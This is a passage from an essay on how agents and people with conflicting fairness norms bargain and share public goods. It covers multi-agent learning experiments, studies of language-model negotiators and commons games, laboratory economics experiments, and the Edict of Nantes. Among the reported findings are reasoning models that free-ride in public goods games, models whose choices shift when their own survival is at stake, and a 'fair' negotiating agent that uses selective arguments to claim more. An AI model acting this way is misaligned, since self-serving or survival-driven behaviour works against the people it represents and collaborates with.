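| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin game | Yes | No |
| Repeated concert game with unequal payoffs | No | Yes |
| Bargaining coin game | Yes | Yes |

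In the coin game, which Kimi K2's programs played on a grid, both agents do best when each leaves coins of the other's colour alone.

The researchers designed the bargaining coin game, in which two coins appear at a time. The agents can take the "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and only the agent of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total, but one agent benefits more from it than the other. Someone who also cares about equality would occasionally let the poorer agent take a disagreement coin without punishing it.

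Agents learned these games by one of two methods. In the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward, but takes into account how the adjustment will affect what its opponent learns next. LOLA doesn't use a welfare function.

The second method is a version of tit for tat for games with many possible situations, adapted from work by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. It works as follows:

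1. The designer chooses a welfare function, and the agent learns a pair of cooperative policies that maximises it.
2. The agent also learns a punishment policy that makes the opponent's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, the agent follows its half of the cooperative pair and checks whether the opponent gains by departing from the other half.
4. If so, the agent punishes the opponent for a period that it works out by simulating future play.

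The tit-for-tat agents used one of two welfare functions: the sum of payoffs, or that sum minus a penalty for any gap between the agents' recent rewards. The second function differs from the worst-off rule but can rank the same concert first. If the penalty is b for each unit of inequality in a round, Bach scores 5 − 3b and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky ranks first when b is more than 1/3.

### Agents trained together and agents trained apart

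AI researchers call it self-play when an agent plays with the partner it trained with, and cross-play when it plays with a partner from a separate training run. Cross-play is the better test for the two companies' agents, which will not have trained together.

Stastny and colleagues needed a score for cooperation that didn't favour any one principle. For each welfare function, they measured how far a pair of agents had got from the disagreement point towards the best possible result, as a fraction of the full distance. The pair's score was the highest of these fractions. In the concert game, with the sum and the worst-off rule as the welfare functions, always going to Bach scores 1 because it gives the largest possible sum. Always going to Stravinsky also scores 1, because it gives the worst-off player as much as possible. Constant mismatches score 0. A pair therefore scores below 1 only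 if it falls short on both principles.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, agents generally cooperated as well with strangers as with their training partners. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when agents played strangers with the same welfare function, and steeply when the strangers had a different one.

LOLA agents had trouble in the concert game even though nobody had given them a fairness principle. During training, some pairs settled on one Pareto-optimal outcome and some on another, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, where there was only one way to cooperate, every pair of agents that hadn't trained together cooperated.

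The tit-for-tat agents failed in two ways. In the concert game, they kept choosing different concerts, because a mismatch benefits neither agent and so didn't count as cheating. In the bargaining coin game, an agent sometimes mistook its opponent's principle for cheating and punished the opponent. Two agents that both aim at an impartial result can therefore punish each other. The researchers prove that in some repeated games this mutual punishment can last forever, if each agent permanently punishes the first departure from its own norm.

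Some of the researchers' choices made the contrast clearer than ordinary training might. They discarded runs of the concert game in which agents trained on the sum learned to go to Stravinsky. They also chose the training settings that worked best in self-play. In the bargaining coin game, nearly all LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes, so the researchers labelled the slightly less equal ones "utilitarian". These agents did only a little worse when paired with the others, which isn't surprising given how similar the two groups were.

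### Agents that can change principles

The researchers then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. An agent starts with one function from its set. If it notices its opponent following a different function, it picks again from its set, possibly at random. It punishes only behaviour it still considers cheating after picking again.

Suppose both agents in the concert game accept both principles and pick again at random after every mismatch. They have an even chance of matching in each round, so on average they waste one round before they settle. The average is the same if only one agent is flexible, because it keeps picking at random until it matches the other. Coordination fails only if the agents share no principle, as when one accepts only the outcome with the larger sum and the other only the more equal outcome.

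The bargaining coin game gave less tidy results. The table shows the normalised scores in cross-play.

| | Second agent accepts sum only | Second agent accepts equality only | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent accepts equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent accepted only the sum and the second accepted only equality (the sum with a penalty for inequality), the cooperation score was only 0.12. A flexible second agent raised the score to 0.69, and a flexible first agent raised it to 0.91.

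When the two principles were swapped, the agents still scored 0.92, although they had no principle in common. This is probably because the cooperation coin favours one agent, which becomes richer. If the richer agent cares only about the sum and the poorer one cares about equality, the poorer one takes disagreement coins to catch up and the richer one punishes it. If they swap principles, the richer agent would tolerate this, but the poorer one doesn't do it. Each is then more generous than the other requires, so neither punishes the other. Generosity didn't help in the concert game, because two agents that each insist on the other's favourite concert still end up at different concerts.

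### Why flexible agents lose out

An agent that accepts either principle ends up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. The concert game shows how much it can lose this way. Suppose each company can release a firm agent, which accepts only the principle that favours the company, or a flexible one, which accepts both. The average payoffs are as follows, excluding the opening rounds in which the agents search for a match.

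| | Column is firm | Column is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Row is firm | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If the opponent is flexible, each side does better by being firm, which gets Row 4 instead of 3, and Column 2 instead of 1.5. Being flexible is better only when the opponent is firm. As with the greedy and firm programs, there are two equilibria, each with one side firm and the other flexible, and the companies prefer different ones.

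Stastny and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They argue that adding a principle to the set a company's agent accepts makes neither side worse off, and that fear of a breakdown gives each company a reason to add one. Both points hold when the other agent accepts only one principle. But if Column is already flexible, Row's payoff falls by 1 when Row becomes flexible too.

The researchers also show that better programming can't remove this trade-off. Suppose Row's agent follows an equilibrium policy for Bach and Column's agent follows one for Stravinsky. Row can't average more than 2 when they meet. If it could, Row would gain by switching to its Bach policy in the Stravinsky arrangement, so that arrangement wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Column can't average more than 1. They could reach both limits by spending a third of the rounds together at each concert and going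 to different concerts in the rest. Any agent that exceeds its limit with strangers must sometimes give way, and an opponent can then exploit it.

The companies could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand how their agents should settle a clash of principles, for example by tossing a coin to choose one. Stastny and colleagues call such a rule a higher-order norm. But companies can disagree about higher-order norms too, and Nash's rule already recommends a coin toss between the two concerts.

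### How much the agents had to agree on

The results support the critics who said that the moral dispute returns when parties have to choose among equilibria. The tit-for-tat agents were willing to cooperate, could punish cheating and knew each other's payoffs, but they still got almost nothing when their principles clashed. Their conditional strategy was not enough because each agent applied its own idea of what counted as cooperating.

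But the agents didn't need to agree on all their values either. One shared principle was enough in the concert game, even if each agent would have preferred a different one. They may not even need a shared principle, as long as their principles recommend the same thing in the game at hand. For example, if one company accepted only Nash's rule and the other only Gauthier's, their agents would both toss the coin and cooperate perfectly.

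Agreeing on a welfare function didn't guarantee success. Agents that shared one still did slightly worse with strangers than with their training partners. In the bargaining coin game, two agents that both cared only about the sum of their payoffs scored 0.82, while one pair with different principles scored 0.92. Regan's Whiff and Poof could similarly fail to reach the best outcome despite sharing a goal.

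All these results assume that agents know each other's rewards. Tit-for-tat agents must know them both in training and in play, and the LOLA agents in the two simpler games needed them in training. Stastny and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic, because people often have reasons to misreport their preferences. Suppose both companies agree to maximise the sum, but Column's company claims that Stravinsky is worth 3.5 to its agent when it is really worth 2. The reported sums are then 5.5 for Stravinsky and 5 for Bach, so the agents go to Stravinsky and Column gets 2 instead of 1. Companies that agree about fairness can therefore still conflict over the facts they need to apply it.

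### Language models that divide a surplus

The agents of 2021 were small networks that couldn't talk. Stastny and colleagues hoped that later agents could discuss which principle to use, and language models can at least have that discussion. Some early models showed the same contrast between games. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma at least as much as a typical person, but language models did much worse in Bach or Stravinsky. One remedy is to have the model predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

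Newer models can also fail to coordinate when they share the same goal. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and another, Bob, has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp at no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which guarantees a correct guess but reduces the gain to 5. Removing the wall is the sensible choice because the players have never agreed on what the lamp means. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated a lit lamp as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog.

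The researchers then gave every model the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine such games, the instruction reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made models too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, though Claude Opus 5 did so more often when it reasoned for longer. The players always wanted the same outcome, so this is evidence that a shared rule of conduct helps, not that shared ethics does.

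In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) studied agents with conflicting interests. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, bargained over road space, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. They had up to five rounds. In each round, both publicly claimed a share of the road, and they reached a deal if their claims added up to no more than the whole. Each extra round cut the value of the result by 10%. If they never agreed, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic. The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to find a division fair to both sides, and ran 135 trials of each combination of instructions. The results below are for agents that also received information about traffic and safety.

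| Instructions | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 55% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 84% |
| Both fair | 99% |

Aggressive agents did worst when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense. Every impartial principle would then allow an even split, but the agents agreed in only one of 15 trials because neither was looking for a fair division. In the other 14, each side still ended up with half the road, but that half was worth only about two thirds of its original value.

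A shared aim of fairness helped a great deal overall. Pairs of fair agents nearly always agreed, though they sometimes claimed so little that part of the road went unused. They met the researchers' standard for efficient use in 73% of trials. Pairs of aggressive agents met it in only 31% because they usually failed to agree, but almost all the agreements they did reach were efficient.

A fair agent could still argue in its own interest. When the human drivers' agent had information about traffic, it argued that people react slowly and so need larger safety gaps and more road. The information was accurate enough, but the agent used it to justify asking for more. Without that information, agreement between this fair agent and an aggressive one rose from 55% to 70%.

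*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a companion study, found escalating conflict in every failed negotiation and in only 2.7% of successful ones. In successful negotiations, agents under pressure were more likely to lower their claims, even if they kept arguing. This is a correlation, and escalation may be as much a result of incompatible demands as a cause of failure.

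Language models often favor an equal split, which works poorly when the parties need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents needed shared resources for different projects, and both asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds, the agents could have reached a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, at 15.9%, and GPT-5 Mini least often, at 10.7%. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models ranked ideas of fairness in the same order as people but demanded more before they called a division fair. This higher standard could lead them to reject deals that would benefit everyone.

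Large differences between the parties may also weaken a model's tendency to treat them alike. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents behaved symmetrically while the gap between their valuations was small, then switched suddenly to selfish play as it grew. If other models behave the same way, they will be least cooperative in the asymmetric games where principles of fairness conflict.

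A high rate of agreement can hide all this. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models acting as buyers and sellers agreed easily across 160 tasks, but seldom on good terms. Claude came close to the largest possible joint gain in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Their results were both close to that maximum and reasonably even in only 8.5% and 8.1% of tasks, respectively. Easy agreement may mean one side isn't bargaining hard enough. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of fairness and agents programmed to maximise their gains often refused. A firm opponent would probably do well against the language models, much as it does against a flexible agent in the concert game.

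Instructing a model to follow a principle doesn't ensure that it will. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), models played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Models told to be greedy or selfless didn't go far enough in either direction.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) found something similar with full ethical theories. Two agents debated for three rounds how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One received documents on an ethical theory, and the other received either no theory or instructions to discriminate against certain groups. The researchers ran 600 debates with two older open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The first agent's allocations scored 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian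 measure, when it had utilitarian documents, and 5.54 when its documents favoured giving priority to the disadvantaged. A company that trains its agent on a principle may therefore not know which principle the agent will follow.

Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can lead to fairer allocations than either agent would reach alone, though the effect seems more modest in their figures. When the first agent followed Rawls's theory, its final allocations met an average of 59% of the worst-off patient's needs, while its discriminating opponent's met 6%. Each agent submitted its own allocation, so neither had to accept the other's or risk getting nothing. The 2021 study is still the more direct test of rival principles, because its agents lost their payoffs if they couldn't agree on one.

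## Experiments on groups that hold rival norms

People who disagree about fairness still have to share the cost of things like roads and flood defences. Economists use the public goods game to study how they do this. Each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a project that benefits everyone.

In a standard version, four people each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into the project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A person who contributes g when the group's total is G therefore ends up with

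20 − g + 0.4G.

Suppose the four contribute 4, 5, 6 and 8 tokens. The total is 23, so each gets 9.2 from the project.

| Contribution | Tokens kept | Received from project | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9.2 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 9.2 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 9.2 | 23.2 |
| 8 | 12 | 9.2 | 21.2 |

Everyone does better than the 20 they would have had without a project, but the least generous person does best. Each token a person gives costs her 0.6 after her own share of the return, and earns the other three a total of 1.2. If all four gave everything, each would get 32. If one gave nothing and the other three gave everything, she would get 44 and they would get 24 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players, and a selfish person contributes nothing, no matter what the others do.

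### How many people cooperate conditionally

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used this version of the game to find out how people's contributions depend on those of others. Each of 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them economists, first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table saying how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. In each group, the throw of a die picked one member whose table would count, and the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost real money, and the students earned about $21 on average.

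The players knew they would play only once, so unlike the construction firms, they had nothing to gain by building a reputation.

| Type | Students | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 | Gave more when others gave more |
| Free riders | 13 | Gave nothing whatever others did |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | Roughly matched others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less |
| Other | 3 | Gave one token throughout, or followed no clear pattern |

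Half the students (22) were willing to cooperate conditionally even when it cost them money, but only four of them exactly matched the others' average contribution. Most gave somewhat less than that average, and only about 12% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above it.

The sample is small. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication of the experiment. Herrmann and Thöni ran that replication in Russia in 2009 and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

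Fischbacher and colleagues think their result explains why contributions nearly always fall when groups play repeatedly. In a group of four, for example, three people might each match the average the others gave in the previous round, while the fourth gives nothing. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, each of them sees the others give an average of 6.7, so each gives 6.7 in the second round. They give 4.4 in the third round, 3 in the fourth, and about a quarter of a token by the tenth. Three quarters of this group wanted to cooperate and agreed on how to do it, but withholding money to punish the free rider hurts the other cooperators just as much.

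For this reason, many experiments let members pay to reduce the earnings of a particular person. When everyone benefits equally from the project, groups with this power often keep contributions high, sometimes at the maximum. The obvious norm for these groups to enforce is that everyone gives the same amount.

### Equal contributions or equal earnings

That changes when some members gain more from the project than others. In *Covenants before the swords*, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020) studied groups of four in which each token put into the project paid 0.6 to two members and 0.3 to the other two, so two rules look fair.

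| Rule | High-return members give | Low-return members give | High-return members earn | Low-return members earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives everything | 20 | 20 | 48 | 24 |
| Everyone earns the same | 20 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

Under both rules, each person earns more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. The first rule produces the larger total, 144 compared with 120, while the second gives everyone the same earnings. Either rule can become stable if members can punish people who give too little, so the group has a bargaining problem much like the one about the concert.

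In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl surveyed people who weren't playing and had no money at stake, and found that they held clear but conflicting views about what each member should give. In their experiment, all the groups without punishment slid towards contributing nothing, whether or not their members had equal returns. Koch and colleagues report that with punishment, 40% of the mixed groups reached full contributions and most of the rest seemed to settle on a compromise between the two rules. But Reuben and Riedl didn't allow anyone to retaliate against punishment.

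Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, allowed retaliation. After one member punished another, the target could punish back, the first could punish again, and so on. They expected people to accept punishment for breaking a rule they recognised, but to resent it if they thought they had behaved properly. A low-return member who gives 5 tokens may think she has done her full share, while a high-return member may focus on the 15 she kept.

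The results fit this prediction. According to Koch and colleagues, punishment was about three times as likely to start a feud in groups with unequal returns as in groups with equal ones. Contributions held up about equally well in both, but members of the unequal groups spent so much on feuding that they lost everything they had gained from the extra cooperation that punishment produced. Measuring only contributions would have missed this damage. The tit-for-tat agents that mistook another principle for cheating had a similar problem, though neither they nor the people in this experiment could explain themselves to each other.

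### Talking before punishing

Koch and colleagues wanted to know how much of the feuding came from real disagreement and how much from uncertainty about what the others considered fair. If uncertainty caused most of the feuding, a short conversation should prevent most of it.

The researchers recruited 204 students in the Netherlands and Abu Dhabi. Each session began with ten minutes of turning words into code, and the two best performers in each group got the higher return. The researchers did this to make the inequality look earned, so that people would object to it less. The groups then played 20 rounds. Some groups could punish throughout and chat online only in the first half, some could punish throughout and chat only in the second half, and some could chat but never punish. For a fee of 1 unit per round, a player could take any amount from the others' earnings for that round. The round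 ended only when nobody wanted to punish any more.

When the chat came first, nearly 90% of groups agreed on what each member should give. When punishment was available, members almost always kept to the agreement. Groups that had agreed punished about 95% less than groups that had not. Groups with both chat and punishment also contributed and earned more than groups with only one.

Many members still disagreed about what was fair after they had talked. Agreeing on a rule of conduct was enough to prevent most of the fighting, even without agreement on the ethical standard behind it. About 80% of the agreements asked for less than full contributions, usually by letting the low-return members give less. These groups gave up some of the possible gains for greater equality, even though the experiment was designed to make inequality acceptable.

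The timing of communication mattered a great deal. Groups that could talk only in the second half had already had ten rounds to punish each other, and those with a history of feuding were less likely to reach an understanding later. Talking reduced the punishment but didn't end it. Agents that follow a conditional strategy also respond to past injuries, including those that came from a misunderstanding.

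An agreement also needs enforcement. In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015) studied groups whose members could talk and reward one another with money but couldn't punish one another. Koch and colleagues report that almost all of these groups agreed on a rule, but that some members broke it after agreeing to it.

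Koch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dekel and others in which the project benefited a group of three as a whole but left one member worse off. The usual remedies, talking and punishment, did not increase contributions. This result is relevant to critics of the conditional view, who complain that it studies only cases in which everyone can gain. The members may have been right not to contribute, since many people would think it wrong to make one person worse off to benefit two others.

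### When disagreement did no harm

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave participants unequal returns and inferred that the participants disagreed about norms. Unequal returns could also cause trouble in other ways, such as by making the game more confusing. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, measured the disagreement directly and then controlled how much each group had.

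In one study, 192 people, nearly all students at Utrecht University, were asked what each member of a group of three should give if one got a return of 0.75 per token and the other two got 0.50. About a fifth of the participants gave each of the three most popular answers.

| View | High-return member gives | Low-return members give | High-return member earns | Low-return members earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
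| Everyone gives everything | 20 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Everyone earns the same | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| A mixture of the two | 15 | 10 | 31.25 | 27.50 |

The researchers then sorted people into 64 groups, half with similar views and half with different ones, without telling anyone how the groups were formed. In the groups with different views, the highest and lowest opinions on how much more the high-return member should give were 7.7 tokens apart on average, compared with 1.2 in the groups with similar views. Each group played ten rounds, and after each round, members could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another member.

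Disagreement within a group had no detectable effect on giving or punishment. People in like-minded groups gave about 13.6 tokens on average, people in divided groups gave about 14.2, and both kinds of group punished little, and about equally. A group's average opinion about how much people should give mattered much more. In the early rounds it predicted almost perfectly how much the group gave, and the relationship remained fairly strong to the end.

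People in the divided groups tolerated both rules and punished members who followed neither. They rarely punished a low-return member who gave at least 10 tokens, which is enough for equal earnings if the high-return member gives 20, even though only a minority of them thought equal earnings was the right rule. They did punish a high-return member who gave only 10, because neither rule allows that. About 60% of all participants gave the same answer after the game as before it, and those in divided groups were no more likely than the others to change their minds. Nor did they compromise much more in what they gave.

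Stastny and colleagues had to build this tolerance into their agents by giving them a list of acceptable principles, whereas the students already had it. The students also seem to have lost less by being tolerant than a flexible agent does in the concert game, because players in the public goods game can get something without choosing the same action.

Still, the Utrecht experiment was an easy test in at least two ways. Punishers were anonymous, to keep revenge out of the results, so nobody could start the kind of feud that ruined the gains in the 2012 experiment. The low-return members also had little to fight about, because they earned 30 units whether everyone gave everything or everyone earned the same. Equality only reduced the high-return member's earnings, by 15 units. In the groups that Koch and colleagues studied, the low-return members earned 6 units more under equality, so the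 dispute about fairness was also about money.

The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers estimate that, comparing group with group, they had a 61% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They add that disagreement might have done more harm if the members had known about it. This is plausible, but in the experiment with early chat, members learned that they disagreed and usually settled on a rule anyway.

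### Dividing money that two people have earned

Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, tested a harder case, the ultimatum game, in which one player can reject the other's offer and leave both with nothing. They had the players earn the money first. Five days before the experiment, they sent 92 students at the University of Leipzig a seven-page article about the Palace of Westminster. In the laboratory, each student answered 20 questions about it and earned a euro for each correct answer. The researchers then pooled the earnings of each pair of students for them to divide.

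Suppose one student has earned €15 and her partner €5. Under an equality norm, each should get €10. Under an equity norm, each should get a share in proportion to what they put in, so €15 and €5. If the student who earned €15 believes in equity, she may offer €5. A partner who believes in equality may reject this as an insult, leaving both with nothing. But if the two swap norms, she offers €10 to someone who would have been content with €5. The difference in norms causes losses only when each person's norm gives that person more than the other's norm allows.

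Winter and colleagues adapted a model from Bicchieri to work out when a deal is possible. Let n be the share of the money that a person thinks they deserve, and let k measure how strongly they object to getting less. A share x that falls short of n is worth

x − k(n − x)

and rejecting it is worth 0. The person will therefore accept x only if it is at least

kn/(1 + k).

A deal is possible if the two people's minimum shares add up to no more than 1. If they hold the same norm, the shares they think they deserve add up to exactly 1, and each will accept a bit less than their own share, so some deal always exists, however strong their principles. If they hold different norms, strong principles (a high k) can make a deal impossible. In the example above, the first student thinks she deserves 3/4 and her partner thinks he deserves 1/2. With k at 3 for both, they need at least 0.56 and 0.38, which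 leaves a little room for a deal. With k at 9, they need 0.675 and 0.45, which add up to more than 1.

To see which norms the students held, the researchers asked each of them for an offer, and for the lowest offer they would accept, at each of the 21 amounts their partner might have earned.

| Norm | As proposers | As responders |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 54% | 52% |
| Equity | 39% | 25% |
| Self-interest only | 3% | 20% |
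| Whichever norm pays better | 3% | 3% |

Few students openly picked the norm that paid them more. This is some evidence against the suspicion that talk of fairness is usually a cover for self-interest, although the students were deciding over small sums in a laboratory.

The researchers then used these answers to simulate every pairing of the students who followed equality or equity in both roles. Responders rejected 39% of offers when the two students held different norms and 32% when they held the same one. The difference came entirely from proposers who believed in equality. Responders who shared that norm rejected 31% of their offers, while responders who believed in equity rejected 44%. Proposers who believed in equity were rejected about 35% of the time whichever norm the responder held. Students also failed to agree more often when the gap in earnings was larger, from about 25% of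 the time when they had contributed similar amounts to about 55% when one of them had contributed almost everything.

A shared norm helped, but nearly a third of the offers between people who shared one still failed. According to the model, these people could always have reached a deal if they had known how much the other would compromise. In the experiment they had to guess, and some proposers offered slightly less than the fair share and ended up with nothing. Sharing a norm in principle is much less useful if one person thinks it allows a small deviation in their own favour and the other doesn't. The students' choices were also hypothetical until the computer matched them with a partner, and they might have responded differently to a real offer from another person.

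Punishment worked differently here than in the public goods games. A responder could enforce a norm only by destroying the money, and because the game lasted a single round, the loss could not protect any later cooperation.

### What others do and what others approve of

The Utrecht students could see what the other members gave, but they had to guess what the others thought was right. About 60% guessed that the others shared their view exactly. Many of these students were wrong but still cooperated.

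Bicchieri's account of norms involves two expectations: what people expect others to do, and what they believe others think they should do. In *Do the Right Thing* (2009), she and the economist Erte Xiao tested which matters more, using a dictator game in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. They gave the dictators information about other players that suggested either fair or selfish behaviour, and either fair or selfish views of how people should behave. When the two conflicted, the dictators' choices depended on what they expected others to do. After accounting for this, Bicchieri and Xiao found that beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect.

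This supports the conditional view, since people who hear that everyone praises fairness but nobody practises it mostly don't practise it either. But the receiver in a dictator game can't punish anyone. In the public goods games, players may punish whatever they disapprove of, so it helps to know what the others approve of. A low-return member who gives 10 tokens is safe from punishment only because the others think that amount is acceptable.

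### Language models in public goods and commons games

Language-model agents face a related problem when they share a resource they can use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent decides how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons are left and the lake fills up again. If each takes 12, only 40 are left, which grow to 80. If they take 12 each again the next month, 20 are left, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

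The researchers tested 15 models, using the same model for all five agents in a run. Only the most capable models fished sustainably, and even the best lasted the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. Five copies of one model presumably have much the same values, so this is a case of shared values without cooperation, like that of Whiff and Poof. Being able to talk made an important difference, as it did for the groups in the Netherlands and Abu Dhabi.

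Piatti, Jin and colleagues also tested a form of moral reasoning called universalization, which asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They told each agent that if everyone caught more than a certain amount, the number of fish would fall. Agents given this reminder kept the lake from running out of fish for significantly longer. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning, because the reminder also told the agents how much they could safely catch. An entirely selfish agent that wanted to keep fishing next month would find this information just as useful, provided it expected the others to limit their catch too.

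Later work found that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game in which agents could choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Some ordinary models kept contributions high throughout, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often became free riders. Each token an agent contributes is a loss to that agent, so working out the payoffs correctly can lead a model to contribute less.

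Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared moral reasons with strategic ones more directly in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025). They put models into prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games where the selfish move would also break a moral obligation, and used neutral versions of the same games for comparison. No model behaved morally throughout. The models' choices varied with the kind of obligation, how the other players behaved and whether the agent's own survival was at risk. The models therefore still acted conditionally when the game was described in moral terms, and to predict their choices, a partner would have needed to know the situation as well as their professed values.

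These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave quite differently. Their results are also weak evidence about people. A model has probably read about public goods experiments during training, so it may be repeating what it has learned about how participants behave, and it has no money to lose. A hundred runs of one model are closer to asking one person a hundred times than to asking a hundred people, so they can't replace the Zurich experiment as a measure of how many people are free riders.

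## Truces between religions and Rawls's objection to them

Unlike the people in these experiments, who disagreed about how to share some money and could go home afterwards, Catholics and Protestants in early modern France disagreed about how to save souls and had to go on living in the same kingdom. They fought eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598. Henry IV, who had led the Protestants until he became a Catholic in 1593, ended the last of them with the Edict of Nantes. Most states at the time allowed only one form of worship, and *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (van der Linden, 2022) calls the edict an unusual experiment in coexistence. It lasted until 1685, when Henry's grandson Louis XIV revoked it.

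Philosophers call a truce of this kind a modus vivendi, because each side keeps it only while keeping it serves its interests.

### What Catholics and Protestants agreed to

Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* lists the edict's main terms. Protestants, known as Huguenots, received freedom of conscience, access to public office, and courts with judges from both religions. They could worship publicly only in certain places, and never at court or within five leagues of Paris. Catholics got back every church building they had lost. Priests could say mass throughout the kingdom, and Protestants had to pay them tithes.

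Henry also let the Huguenots hold 150 places of refuge for eight years, with their own garrisons in 51 of them. This concession gave them some means of resisting if the Catholics broke the agreement, but the concession's legal basis was weak. Henry declared the edict "perpetual and irrevocable", and the high courts had to register its main articles, but the fortresses depended on a separate royal warrant. History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598* points out that the king could withdraw such a warrant at any time.

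Neither side had given up its larger aim. Dees (1999) explains in *Establishing Toleration* that many people on both sides thought salvation required belonging to a community that held the true faith, so that permanently accepting the other religion would mean abandoning its followers to damnation. Even people who didn't believe this tended to think that a state divided by religion could not last. Henry hoped that peace would help bring the Protestants back to the Catholic Church, while many Huguenots hoped to use it to recover their strength and convert more of the country. The two sides had agreed on rules of conduct and, for the moment, on a king who would enforce them, but not on what a good outcome would be.

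### How the truce came apart

A Catholic fanatic assassinated Henry in 1610. His widow, Marie de Médici, a devout Catholic, governed for their young son Louis XIII, and the most important Protestant at court soon left the government. Dees describes the change as a game in which each side can keep the truce or fight. The table gives a shortened version of his rankings, where the Catholics' ranking comes first and 1 is the best outcome.

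| Outcome | In 1600 | In 1615, as the Huguenots saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the truce | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Only the Catholics fight | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Only the Huguenots fight | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Both fight | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |

In 1600, the Catholics and the Huguenots each did best by keeping the truce, because both expected the king to punish whoever broke it. By 1615, the Huguenots believed that the Catholics could attack without punishment and would do so whatever the Huguenots did. The Huguenots' best response was therefore to fight, although both sides still preferred the truce to open war.

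Many Huguenots joined an aristocratic revolt at about this time. In 1620, Louis XIII marched an army into Béarn, a largely Protestant principality. The Huguenots took this as the start of a wider campaign and rebelled unsuccessfully. The peace treaties of 1622 and 1629 confirmed their right to worship but took away their fortresses, leaving them dependent on the king's goodwill.

Louis XIV interpreted the edict more and more narrowly after 1660. From 1681, his officials lodged soldiers in Protestant homes to force the families to convert. In October 1685, he banned Protestant worship, ordered the destruction of Protestant churches, and gave pastors two weeks to convert or leave. He forbade other Protestants to emigrate, but van der Linden estimates that 150,000 of the 730,000 had escaped by 1700.

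### The dispute about the causes

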